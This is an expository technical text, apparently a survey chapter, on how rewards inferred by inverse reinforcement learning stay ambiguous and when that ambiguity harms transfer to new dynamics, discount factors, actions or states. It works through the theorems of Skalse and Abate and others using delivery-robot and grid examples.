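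The defender's position is weaker when the training software adds the extra term by default. Some algorithms, such as causal entropy maximisation, add a bonus for choosing more randomly, and Skalse and colleagues show that the resulting policy depends on the scale of the reward. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and the robot makes a single choice between its routes, it takes the short one 88% of the time with the original reward and almost always with ten times that reward. An owner who didn't know about the bonus would reasonably say they were just optimising the reward.

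### Explaining or judging the demonstrator

Some people who infer a reward don't want a policy. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish two main motives for inferring a reward. One is imitation, for which it is not fundamentally important whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions. The other, which they mainly had in mind, is to understand an agent's preferences and motives. Biologists, for example, have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animal behaviour.

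For this purpose, even ambiguity that never changes a policy can matter. In the earlier lift example, the demonstrator minds crowded lifts under one reward but not under the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which is right. Potential shaping can also mislead. If a learned reward adds 3.6 for entering a doorway, it suggests that the demonstrator likes doorways, but the addition may only reflect the learner's arbitrary choice among the rewards that fit.

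Judging the demonstrator's competence is just as hard. If β is unknown, taking the short route on 88 of 100 trips fits a person with β = 1 and a short route that is 2 points better as well as it fits a person with β = 0.1 and a short route that is 20 points better. The demonstrator could be fairly reliable with little at stake or unreliable with a great deal at stake, and an employer deciding whether to offer more training would want to know which.

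Premise 3 restricts the owner to choosing a policy, so a defender may fairly call all of this a change of use. But that restriction rules out one of the two main reasons for learning a reward from behaviour.

### When the strict claim holds

The claim that ambiguity matters *only* when deployment differs from training is therefore too strong. A correct version needs more conditions:

Suppose the environment stays the same, the learner has unlimited data from the process it assumes, and all rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies in this environment. An owner who uses the learned reward only to find an optimal policy, and finds one, then gets the highest possible expected total of true reward.

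The condition that the fitting rewards have the same optimal policies is necessary as well as sufficient, as long as the learner might return any reward that fits. If two fitting rewards had different optimal policies, some policy would be optimal under one reward but not the other, and the learner might return the first reward when the second is true.

An owner who wants to do more with the reward needs the fitting rewards to have more in common.

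| What the owner does | What the fitting rewards must share | Data that ensure this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds an optimal policy | The optimal policies | Optimal demonstrations that include every optimal action |
| Settles for a policy that is not the best | The whole policy order | Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, even if β is unknown |
| Adds a penalty or bonus of any kind | Every policy's total, up to one constant | Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with a known β |
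| Explains what the person wants | The reward of every possible step | Boltzmann-rational comparisons of all possible fragments, with a known β |

Each kind of data in the table is also enough for the uses in the rows above it.

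## Which changes in conditions expose which ambiguities

The results so far each hold for a single environment, because which ambiguities are harmless depends on the environment. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor, and S′-redistribution depends on the probabilities of the next states. Whether a step ever occurs depends on the starting states, the dynamics and the available actions. If any of these changes in deployment, two rewards may differ in a way that had no effect in training but has one now.

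A change in the best behaviour is not enough to make ambiguity harmful. If a corridor closes and every fitting reward recommends the same way round it, it still doesn't matter which reward the learner picked. (Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes how it ranks policies, in any environment, so scale plays no part here.)

### Different starting states

In their paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate call it "trivial" to guarantee that a learned reward transfers to new starting states. Potential shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of its starting state. New starting states may change the average reduction, but it is still equal across policies. S′-redistribution does not involve the starting states. Two rewards that ranked all policies alike before the change therefore still do so afterwards.

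This argument assumes that the data reveal the demonstrator's policy in every state. Real demonstrations are trajectories, which show only what the demonstrator does in the states visited.

A demonstrator who is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy tries every action sooner or later, so unlimited trajectories reveal the policy in every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that the only extra ambiguity is in the rewards of unreachable steps. Suppose the delivery robot always starts at the loading bay and the basement door opens only from the inside, so the demonstrations never include the basement. If the owner later starts the robot there, it has to choose between the ramp and the goods lift using rewards for which the learner had no evidence.

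An optimal demonstrator leaves the reward more ambiguous, because its trajectories include only states along the best routes (Theorem 3.6). Suppose the first step of the robot's long route leads to a junction. Turning left there takes three more steps and is worth 7, while turning right takes five more and is worth 5. An optimal demonstrator takes the short route, worth 8, and never reaches the junction. A learned reward that makes left worth 1 and right worth 7 fits these demonstrations, since the best route through the junction is then worth 6, still less than 8. If the robot later starts at the junction, it turns right and gets 5 instead of 7.

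Every route through the junction must be worth less than 8, because otherwise it would have been optimal and the demonstrator would sometimes have taken it. But Skalse and colleagues note that the reward for leaving the visited states can offset later rewards. Turning right could be worth 100 if the step into the junction carried a penalty of more than 92, which a robot that starts at the junction would never incur.

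A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would have resolved the ambiguity by occasionally taking the long route and turning left at the junction 88 times in 100. Noisy comparisons of fragments can determine even the rewards in the basement, since a labeller can judge fragments that start anywhere. If all possible fragments are compared, only the rewards for impossible steps remain ambiguous, and those steps stay impossible when the starting state changes.

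Starting more often in some familiar places and less often in others is harmless for all of these kinds of data.

### Different transition dynamics

In the earlier lift example, the reward for calling the lift is either −1 every time, or 0 when it comes empty and −2 when it comes crowded. These two rewards have the same average only because the lift comes crowded half the time. If more people move into the building and the lift comes crowded 60% of the time, the average stays at −1 under the first reward but falls to −1.2 under the second.

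That is a small difference, but other rewards fit the training data equally well. One gives −56 for an empty lift and +54 for a crowded one. This reward averages −1 in training and +10 in deployment, so the robot might call the lift repeatedly.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises the example. Let τ₁ be the training dynamics, τ₂ the deployment dynamics and R₁ the true reward. Choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, and for which

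E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. In training, R₂ is indistinguishable from the true reward to anyone who observes the demonstrator's policy. In deployment, the average rewards of all the affected actions can be anything at all.

The proof takes one state and action at a time and solves two equations. In the case of the lift, with x as the reward for an empty lift and y as the reward for a crowded one, they are

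0.5x + 0.5y = −1
0.4x + 0.6y = 10.

The first equation keeps the training average unchanged, and the second sets the deployment average. The equations have a solution whenever the two probability distributions differ, because each distribution sums to 1 and so neither can be a multiple of the other. Here the solution is x = −56 and y = 54.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the dynamics differ in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in deployment. The result covers any data that could be computed from Q-values, including the policies of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising demonstrators. It also applies to the common practice of learning in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

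Theorem 52 of Skalse and Abate shows that if S′-redistribution cannot be detected from the data, and the dynamics differ between training and deployment in even one state, then at least two rewards that fit the data have different optimal policies in deployment.

### The slippery grid

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a square grid that wraps around at the edges, so an agent that exits on the right reappears on the left. The agent can choose up, down, left or right. In training the grid is slippery, and "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other three actions slip in the same way. In deployment the grid is not slippery, and the agent always moves in the direction it chose.

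Two rewards depend only on the direction in which the agent actually moves.

| Actual movement | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | +3 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 0 | +2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | 0 | −2 |
| Left | −3 | +1 |

On the slippery grid, the average reward for choosing "right" is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 under reward 1 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward 2. Under both, the average is −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". The two rewards therefore differ only by S′-redistribution, so a demonstrator of any of the three standard kinds behaves the same way under either.

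Without slipping, "right" is worth 3 under reward 1 and −1 under reward 2, so the agent goes right under reward 1 and left under reward 2. Suppose reward 1 is the true one, the learner picked reward 2, and γ = 0.9. The agent goes left forever and earns a discounted total of −30, the lowest possible under the true reward, when going right would have earned +30. The agent has become more capable, in that its actions now do exactly what it intends, but it uses this control to do the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted.

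### Maximal distance and the worst case

Theorem 53 strengthens Theorem 52 by measuring how far apart the fitting rewards can be in deployment. Skalse and Abate use a particular STARC metric, which first removes the differences between two rewards that are due to potential shaping and S′-redistribution in the deployment environment. It then treats each reward as a list of numbers, rescales each list to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between them, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

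Two lists of length 1 are at distance 1, the maximum, only when one is the negative of the other. Rewards at this distance therefore rank all policies in opposite orders, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. The two grid rewards are at distance 0 on the slippery grid but at distance 1 once the slipping stops, because the diagonal moves then never happen and, on the remaining moves, reward 2 is reward 1 divided by −3.

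The theorem shows that if the data cannot detect S′-redistribution and the dynamics change at all, the set of rewards that fit the data has diameter 1 in deployment. The diameter is the largest distance between two rewards in the set, or the limit such distances approach. This holds whatever the true reward is, so a lucky choice of demonstrator or task does not help. If two fitting rewards are opposites, at least one must be at a distance of a half or more from the true reward, but the theorem does not show that the learned reward is the opposite of the true one.

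Skalse and Abate admit that this may be surprising when the two sets of dynamics are almost the same. In their earlier paper on misspecification, they wrote that the learned reward's optimal policies would "presumably" be similar to the true reward's in that case, and left the question for later work.

The slippery grid helps reconcile the two statements. Suppose the chance of moving straight rises only from 1/3 to 0.34. Choosing "right" then averages 1.02 under reward 1 and 0.98 under reward 2, so both rewards still recommend it. A reward needs much larger numbers to reverse the recommendation after such a small change. For example, it could give −199 for moving right and +101 for each of the two right diagonals, with the signs reversed on the left. Choosing "right" would still average 1 in training but −1 in deployment.

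So for any two rewards that fit the data, a small enough change in the dynamics does little harm. But any given change, however small, turns some pair of fitting rewards into opposites, and the smaller the change, the more extreme those rewards have to be. A learner with an inductive bias toward moderate values would be unlikely to pick a reward containing −199 and +101, even though that reward fits the data as well as any other.

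Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as essentially worst-case, because a guarantee must hold for every possible reward. The theorems show what the data cannot rule out, but they don't estimate how often a typical learner goes wrong. If the true reward is likely to be simple, and the learner looks for a simple reward, the learned reward may well be close to the true one. Some of the theorems also no longer apply when the possible rewards are restricted in certain ways.

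### Which redistributions matter, and what happens to shaping

Some S′-redistributions don't change how policies are ranked, even when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state earns any reward. It earns 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if the agent moves to a particular other state. A second reward function swaps these two numbers. Under either function, a policy's value is the expected discounted number of times it takes that action in that state, multiplied by the action's average reward. This average may differ between the two functions, but it is either positive under both or zero under both, so they rank all policies in the same order under any dynamics.

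The kind of data matters too, since noisy comparisons of whole trajectories would have distinguished the lift rewards before the lift got busier.

Potential shaping still preserves optimal policies when the dynamics change, if the reward can depend on the next state, because the shaping terms telescope however likely each step is.

The cancellation can fail, however, when the reward depends only on the state and the action. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, explain why, using an environment where the outcome of every action is certain. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, a learner can build the shaping into the reward for the action itself:

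r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

This reward fits the demonstrations, but it contains the training environment's transition function T. If an action leads to a different state in deployment, the agent still receives the bonus for the old destination, and no later penalty cancels it.

Suppose "left" at the robot's starting point leads to the doorway on the short route, and "right" leads to the long route. The doorway has a potential of 4 and every other state has 0. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward adds 3.6 for choosing "left" at the start and subtracts 4 for any action in the doorway. In training, these cancel after discounting. Builders then rearrange the corridors so that "left" leads to the long route and "right" leads to the doorway.

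| After the building work | "Left" (long route) | "Right" (short route) | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 3.9 | 7.1 | right |
| Learned reward | 7.5 | 3.5 | left |

The long route now collects the bonus for a doorway it doesn't pass through, and the short route pays the charge without the bonus.

Writing the reward in terms of states and actions alone therefore solves only part of the problem. Skalse and Abate point out that it rules out S′-redistribution, so Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. But they note that the restricted class still contains rewards that differ by shaping averaged over the next states, which is the general form of the problem Luo and colleagues describe.

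### A different discount factor

A new discount factor exposes potential shaping, because the bonus for entering a state and the penalty for leaving it cancel only at the discount factor used to calculate them. It does not expose S′-redistribution, because the average reward of an action doesn't depend on γ. It also doesn't make any new steps possible.

Theorem 54 of Skalse and Abate shows that if the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping at the training discount factor, and deployment uses a different discount factor, then some rewards that fit the data have different optimal policies in deployment. The only condition on the environment is that, in at least one state, the agent's action affects the next state. Otherwise the agent would never have to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the discount factor could not change which policies are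 optimal. Theorem 55 shows that the set of rewards that fit the data again has diameter 1, the maximum.

Their example has three states: a start, a stopover and a finish. The agent can go straight from the start to the finish or visit the stopover on the way. To shape the reward, assign the stopover a value of X and the other two states a value of 0. At a training discount factor γ₁, this adds γ₁X to the step into the stopover and subtracts X from the step out. At another discount factor γ₂, the worth of the detour changes by

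γ₁X − γ₂X = (γ₁ − γ₂)X.

With γ₁ = 0.9 and X = 100, the step in gains 90 and the step out loses 100. In training, the loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 90 and cancels the gain. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, the loss counts as 99 and the detour is worth 9 less than it should be.

Suppose the true reward is 10 for going straight to the finish, 5 for the step into the stopover and 10 for the step from there to the finish. The shaped reward gives 10, 95 and −90 for the same steps.

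| | Straight to the finish | Via the stopover | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 14 | stopover |
| Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 14 | stopover |
| True reward, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 14.9 | stopover |
| Shaped reward, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 5.9 | straight |

Under the true reward, the detour is the better choice at both discount factors, and its advantage is slightly larger for a more patient agent. But an agent that has learned the shaped reward stops taking the detour at the higher discount factor and loses 4.9.

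If the discount factor falls to 0.8 instead, the shaping makes the detour look 10 better than it is, and an agent might take it when it should go straight. As with dynamics, a smaller change needs a more extreme reward to have the same effect. If the discount factor rises only from 0.9 to 0.901, X has to be 9,000 to take 9 off the value of the detour. (Changing how long a task lasts can also expose shaping.)

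Keeping the discount factor the same can be difficult. The engineer chooses one, but the demonstrator has one too, and in their misspecification paper Skalse and Abate observe that it can be hard to work out afterwards which discount factor produced a given policy. They add that the choice is usually somewhat arbitrary. Human demonstrators may not even have a single discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which means that an extra day's delay matters more when it comes soon than when it is far off.

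Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the demonstrator's was 0.9. The learner misreads the data, so the learned reward may be wrong from the start. Theorem 63 shows that if reward shaping leaves the data unchanged, no discount factor used in deployment, including the demonstrator's own, is guaranteed to correct the error. Theorem 62 gives the corresponding result for a learner who is wrong about the dynamics.

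### Different actions

Suppose the owner fits the delivery robot with an arm that lets it throw a parcel through a hatch onto the recipient's desk. A throw takes one step, so it is worth 9 under a reward of +10 on arrival and −1 per step, compared with 8 for the short route. A robot following this reward throws every parcel. If the true reward also subtracts 5 for a thrown parcel, the robot gets 4 each time instead of 8.

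In training, the robot could not throw anything, so both rewards fit the data perfectly. Throwing is better if the penalty is below 1 and worse if it is above 1, but no demonstration or comparison from training shows which is true. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on how the learner values actions it has not seen. A learner that extends the pattern of arrivals and steps gives throwing a value of 9, while one that gives every unfamiliar action a value of 0 never throws. An excellent record of deliveries along the corridors is not evidence for either approach.

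The theorems above keep the list of actions fixed, but they cover this case if we treat throwing as an action that was always on the list and did nothing in training. Fitting the arm then changes the dynamics of that one action, so by Theorem 4.2 its average reward in deployment can be anything. In this sense, adding an action is an extreme change of dynamics, but it can do harm even when the learned reward is not extreme. A missing penalty of 5 is enough with the arm, whereas the small change of dynamics in the slippery grid did harm only if the learned reward contained numbers like −199.

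Removing an action is safer if the data determined the ranking of all policies. The remaining policies were all available in training, so the learned reward still ranks them correctly. This applies to rewards learned from Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, which determine the full ranking.

Optimal demonstrations may not be enough to identify the best remaining action when one becomes unavailable. In the earlier example of a single choice among three actions, the true values were 10, 9 and 0, and a learned reward with values 10, 0 and 9 fitted the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator. If the first action becomes unavailable, an agent with the learned reward takes the third and earns 0, although it could have earned 9 by taking the second.

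### New states

Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states in training and deployment are very different, because the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

Adding a few states can be enough to cause serious trouble. Suppose the building gains a new wing, two steps from the robot's starting point, and the learned reward happens to give +3 for each step inside it. At γ = 0.9, going to the wing and staying there forever is worth about 22.4, while the best delivery route is worth 7.1, so the robot stops delivering parcels.

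If the learned reward for the wing is too low instead, the robot just avoids the wing and may miss a shortcut. The two kinds of error have different effects because an optimiser seeks the highest total reward. If the learned reward is too high for some new states and too low for others, the agent tends to head for the ones that are too high, so it is not enough for the reward to be right on average across the new states.

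Whether something counts as a new state depends partly on how we describe the environment. The wet floor in the first example is a new state if the state description includes the floor's condition. If "wet" was already listed as a possible condition but had probability zero, mopping the corridor changes the dynamics. Either way, the ambiguity that matters is the reward for a step that never occurred in training.

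The table assumes that the learner had unlimited data and the right model of the demonstrator. Whether each effect happens depends on which reward the learner picked from those that fit the data.

| Change | Ambiguity it exposes | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting states, when the data reveal the policy in every state | None that affects the ranking of policies | None |
| Starting states outside the data | Rewards of steps that were unreachable or, with an optimal demonstrator, never visited | The robot takes the wrong turn at the junction |
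| Probabilities of next states that were already possible | S′-redistribution, and shaping if the reward depends only on state and action | The agent on the grid goes left instead of right |
| A next state that used to be impossible | The reward of the new step | The robot drives through the water |
| Discount factor | Potential shaping | The agent skips a worthwhile stopover |
| An added action | The reward of that action | The robot throws parcels |
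| The loss of the best action | The ranking of the remaining actions, if the demonstrator was optimal | The agent takes the worst action left |
| New states | The rewards of steps into and within them | The robot stays in the new wing and delivers nothing |

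## When a learned reward still works after conditions change

The impossibility theorems about new dynamics and new discount factors assume that any reward function is possible, that the data come from one environment, and that the learner may return any reward that fits the data. Guarantees become possible once an engineer rules out some rewards in advance or collects demonstrations in several environments, because the theorems' assumptions then no longer all hold.

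### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

Restricting the reward to the state and action rules out S′-redistribution but not averaged shaping, so a learned reward that fits the data can still differ from the true one by

γE₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E₁ is the average over next states under the training dynamics. Under the deployment dynamics, with average E₂, the shaping that cancels out is γE₂[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). The learned reward still contains the old average, so it is wrong by

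γ(E₁[Φ(s′)] − E₂[Φ(s′)]).

Suppose the change moves 1% of the probability from a next state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 50. At γ = 0.9, the learned reward for that action is too low by 0.9 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.45. When the builders rearranged the corridors, they moved all of the probability, and the doorway had a potential of 4, so the error was 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

If the learned reward is off by at most e at every step, the total discounted reward it predicts for any policy is off by at most e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The policy that is best under the learned reward therefore earns at most 2e/(1 − γ) less true reward than the best possible policy. With e = 0.45 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 9.

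But demonstrations do not limit the size of the potentials. With a potential of 5,000 instead of 50, the same 1% change causes an error of 45. An engineer can impose a limit by allowing only rewards between −R and R. Two such rewards differ by at most 2R on any step, so the potential that separates them is at most 2R/(1 − γ) in size. For R = 10 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 200, which is still large enough for a small change to do noticeable harm.

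Skalse and Abate prove that restricting the set of possible rewards never invalidates a guarantee but may remove an impossibility result. For example, if every permitted reward function rewards just one kind of step, no two of them differ by shaping, and the theorems about discount factors no longer apply. The restriction helps only if the true reward belongs to the permitted set. If an owner minds crowded lifts but not empty ones, the owner's reward depends on which lift comes. A learner restricted to rewards that depend only on states and actions can record only the average reward for calling the lift, and that average becomes inaccurate when more people move into the building.

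### Rewards that depend only on the state

Requiring that the reward not depend on the action can also rule out shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show when it does. Shaping would have to add the same amount for every action available in a state, so all those actions would have to lead to the same average potential. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, only a potential that is the same in every state meets this condition, which just adds a constant to the reward.

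When the outcome of every action is certain, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

A robot that always alternates between day and night shifts fails this test, because no state leads to both a day state and a night state. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward in every day state and subtracting 10 in every night state changes the total discounted reward only by a fixed amount that depends on the first shift, so the best behavior stays the same. If the owner later lets the robot work two day shifts in a row, a robot that learned the altered reward has a spurious reason to work only days.

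Demonstrations can sometimes show that the restriction was a mistake. A state-only reward has one number per state, far fewer than a policy has, so most policies are not optimal under any reward of this kind. If no state-only reward fits, the true reward must depend on something else. (A good fit doesn't prove the opposite.)

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Suppose the demonstrator keeps working after the builders rearrange the corridors. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the short route about 96% of the time under the true reward, whereas the shaped reward predicts about 2%. A few trips through the new layout are therefore enough to tell the two rewards apart, which was impossible before the change.

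Cao and colleagues generalise this to any demonstrator who maximises causal entropy. In a single environment, every reward that fits the demonstrator's policy π has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the weight on the bonus for randomness and v gives each state any value at all. A building with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and the 100 free values of v make up the difference.

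If the same reward also explains a policy in a second environment, the two expressions for r must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

That gives 400 equations for the 200 unknown values of v₁ and v₂. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine everything except a constant added to every reward.

The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, because it adds the same total to every policy's reward. The delivery robot's trips end, so the constant would have to apply after arrival too. Adding 2 only to the steps before arrival would change the reward per step from −1 to 1, and a robot that discounts future reward little enough would never arrive.

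Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. They put the coefficients of the unknowns in a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each unknown. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where rank is the number of independent constraints and |S| is the number of states. The matrix depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so an engineer who knows them can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.

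Ordinary differences between environments are often enough. Rolland and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics, 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. Two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the agent moved at random also met the rank condition. A single environment can be enough if the demonstrator acts under two discount factors and the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

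### Ambiguity that no number of environments removes

The condition always fails if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Researchers often model weather and stock-market fluctuations this way. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant in such cases.

Suppose a learned reward is right about deliveries but also gives the delivery robot 5 extra points whenever it rains. The robot cannot affect the rain, so the extra points raise every policy's average reward by the same amount and don't change which policy is best. This remains true in any new environment where the robot cannot affect the rain.

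For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also consider a weaker goal than finding the true reward, which is to learn enough from demonstrations in two environments to choose optimally in a third. This is possible exactly when a demonstrator in the third environment would reveal nothing further about the reward, which can be checked with another rank condition.

One experiment tested the weaker condition on a 400-state grid, where the state included a wind direction that the agent could not influence. Each demonstrator acted under a different wind distribution. Adding demonstrators, up to the fourth, narrowed the set of rewards that fit their behavior, but adding more did not narrow it further. The learned reward was still visibly wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind distribution that no demonstrator had faced.

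A model of business investment gave a similar result. A firm chose how much to invest while its productivity varied at random, and the two demonstrators faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, but the condition for transfer still held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the demonstrations determined it exactly.

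### What happens with a limited number of demonstrations

These rank conditions assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that satisfying these conditions may help little when the learner has only a sample of behaviour.

Their example has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. In the first training environment, the agent's actions have no effect. In the second, the only effect is that one action makes the agent slightly more likely to stay in the zero-reward state. Any such difference, however small, satisfies the rank condition.

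Suppose γ = 0.9 and the action raises the chance of staying by one percentage point. A demonstrator who maximises causal entropy with λ = 1 avoids the action about 50.2% of the time, compared with about 49.8% if the reward had the opposite sign. A learner would need tens of thousands of observed choices to tell the two rewards apart, and with fewer it could easily pick the reversed one.

Suppose that in deployment the agent can stay in the good state, and that if it leaves, it always returns one step later. The best policy earns a discounted total of 9.5, averaged over the two starting states. An agent with the reversed reward leaves the good state whenever it can and earns 5.

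Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each environment, the reward changes that cannot be detected from its demonstrations form a flat space. All of these spaces contain the constant changes. If two spaces share only the constants but meet at a very small angle, a reward can be far from the true one even though the difference between them lies close to both spaces. They use the second principal angle, θ, because the shared constants always make the first one zero.

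Let ε̂ measure how far from optimal the demonstrators appear under the learned reward. Theorem 3.10 limits the loss in any new dynamics over the same states and actions to

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the environment and the form of the randomness bonus. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

In practice the guarantee is very weak. For the standard entropy bonus, the bound contains a factor of |A|^(2+H) × exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest permitted reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. With 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ, this factor is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved.

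Their experimental results on the role of the angle are more encouraging. They learned a reward from two demonstrators on a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and tested it under a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions rearranged. When stronger winds made the two training environments more different, the reward transferred better to both test environments.

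### Small changes after training in one environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a guarantee for a single demonstrator. Theorem 3.11 limits the loss in new dynamics to

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θₘₐₓ},

where D is the largest distance between two permitted rewards and θₘₐₓ is the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new. The angle shrinks to zero as the dynamics become more alike.

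D partly explains the apparent conflict between this result and Skalse and Abate's theorem that any change in the dynamics, however small, leaves fitting rewards at the maximum distance from each other. The smaller the change, the more extreme the rewards it turns into opposites, so a fixed D excludes those rewards once the change is small enough.

The two results also measure different things. Skalse and Abate's metric rescales every reward to the same length, so two rewards can be at the maximum distance even if mistaking one for the other causes very little loss. Theorem 3.11 limits the actual loss, so it is more useful for judging how much loss a slightly inaccurate simulator might cause, provided there is a believable limit on the rewards.

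### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, a learner can save effort by choosing where to ask for demonstrations. Villin and colleagues study a learner that requests one demonstration at a time, each in an environment it picks from a fixed pool. A robotics laboratory could create such a pool by varying an object's weight or friction, which is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time.

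During a warm-up, the algorithm uses each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects each demonstration wherever it would add the most information about poorly known parts of the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, doubling the total number of demonstrations roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the worst loss across the pool. The size of the pool affects only the length of the warm-up.

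For an environment outside the pool, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers any part of the reward that matters in the new environment but has no effect on behaviour anywhere in the pool. For instance, if all the buildings in the pool have dry floors, more demonstrations in them won't reveal how the reward treats wet floors.

They tested the method on 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Without the warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. This is the most impressive reduction in the paper, but the proofs cover the version with the warm-up, which caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

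The learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the non-goal cells were equally good.

In a separate experiment, the learners trained on small random environments and were then tested on 1,000 new ones. One training pool was evenly varied, while the other mixed similar environments with very different ones. The table gives the worst loss after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

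| Method | Evenly varied pool | Unevenly varied pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, copying the behaviour transferred better than learning a reward, which is evidence against the usual claim that rewards transfer and policies don't. Results from the evenly varied pool show that using several environments can help a lot, even when the learner just takes them in turn. However, all these environments were small, and the simulated demonstrators behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

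Tests with larger state spaces need a way to decide what the environments have in common. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, give the example of a simulated four-legged robot with different pairs of legs disabled. The leg movements differ between versions, but the torso moves in much the same way. Their method trains one neural network to compress the states from all the source tasks into a shared description, then learns a state-only reward on that description. They report that this reward supports successful learning in new versions of the task. However, their formal condition for transfer compares the source behaviour with the best behaviour in the new task, which the engineer doesn't yet know.

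### Predicting an agent whose reward is known

Even complete knowledge of the reward may not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour in new conditions, because the agent also acts on its beliefs about how the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer from seeing the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting rewards. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always chooses what it believes is best.

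Suppose an AI system chooses between treatments A and B, and blood pressure affects whether the treatments work. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that keeps their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything in the training data.

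| Success rate when the drug fixes blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 80% | 20% |
| Second model | 40% | 80% |

A system that believes the first model will choose treatment A, while a system that believes the second will choose treatment B. The two systems have the same goal and behave identically in training. Across all the models that fit the data, A's advantage in the new setting ranges from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

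The range is wide because 60% of the training patients had a different blood pressure, and nobody knows how they would have responded at the new level. If only 10% had been different, the observer might have learned more. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients given A had the relevant blood pressure and recovered, compared with 20 of every 100 given B. In the new setting, A would then work for at least 80% of patients and B for at most 30%, even if B would have worked in every unknown case, so the system would certainly choose A.

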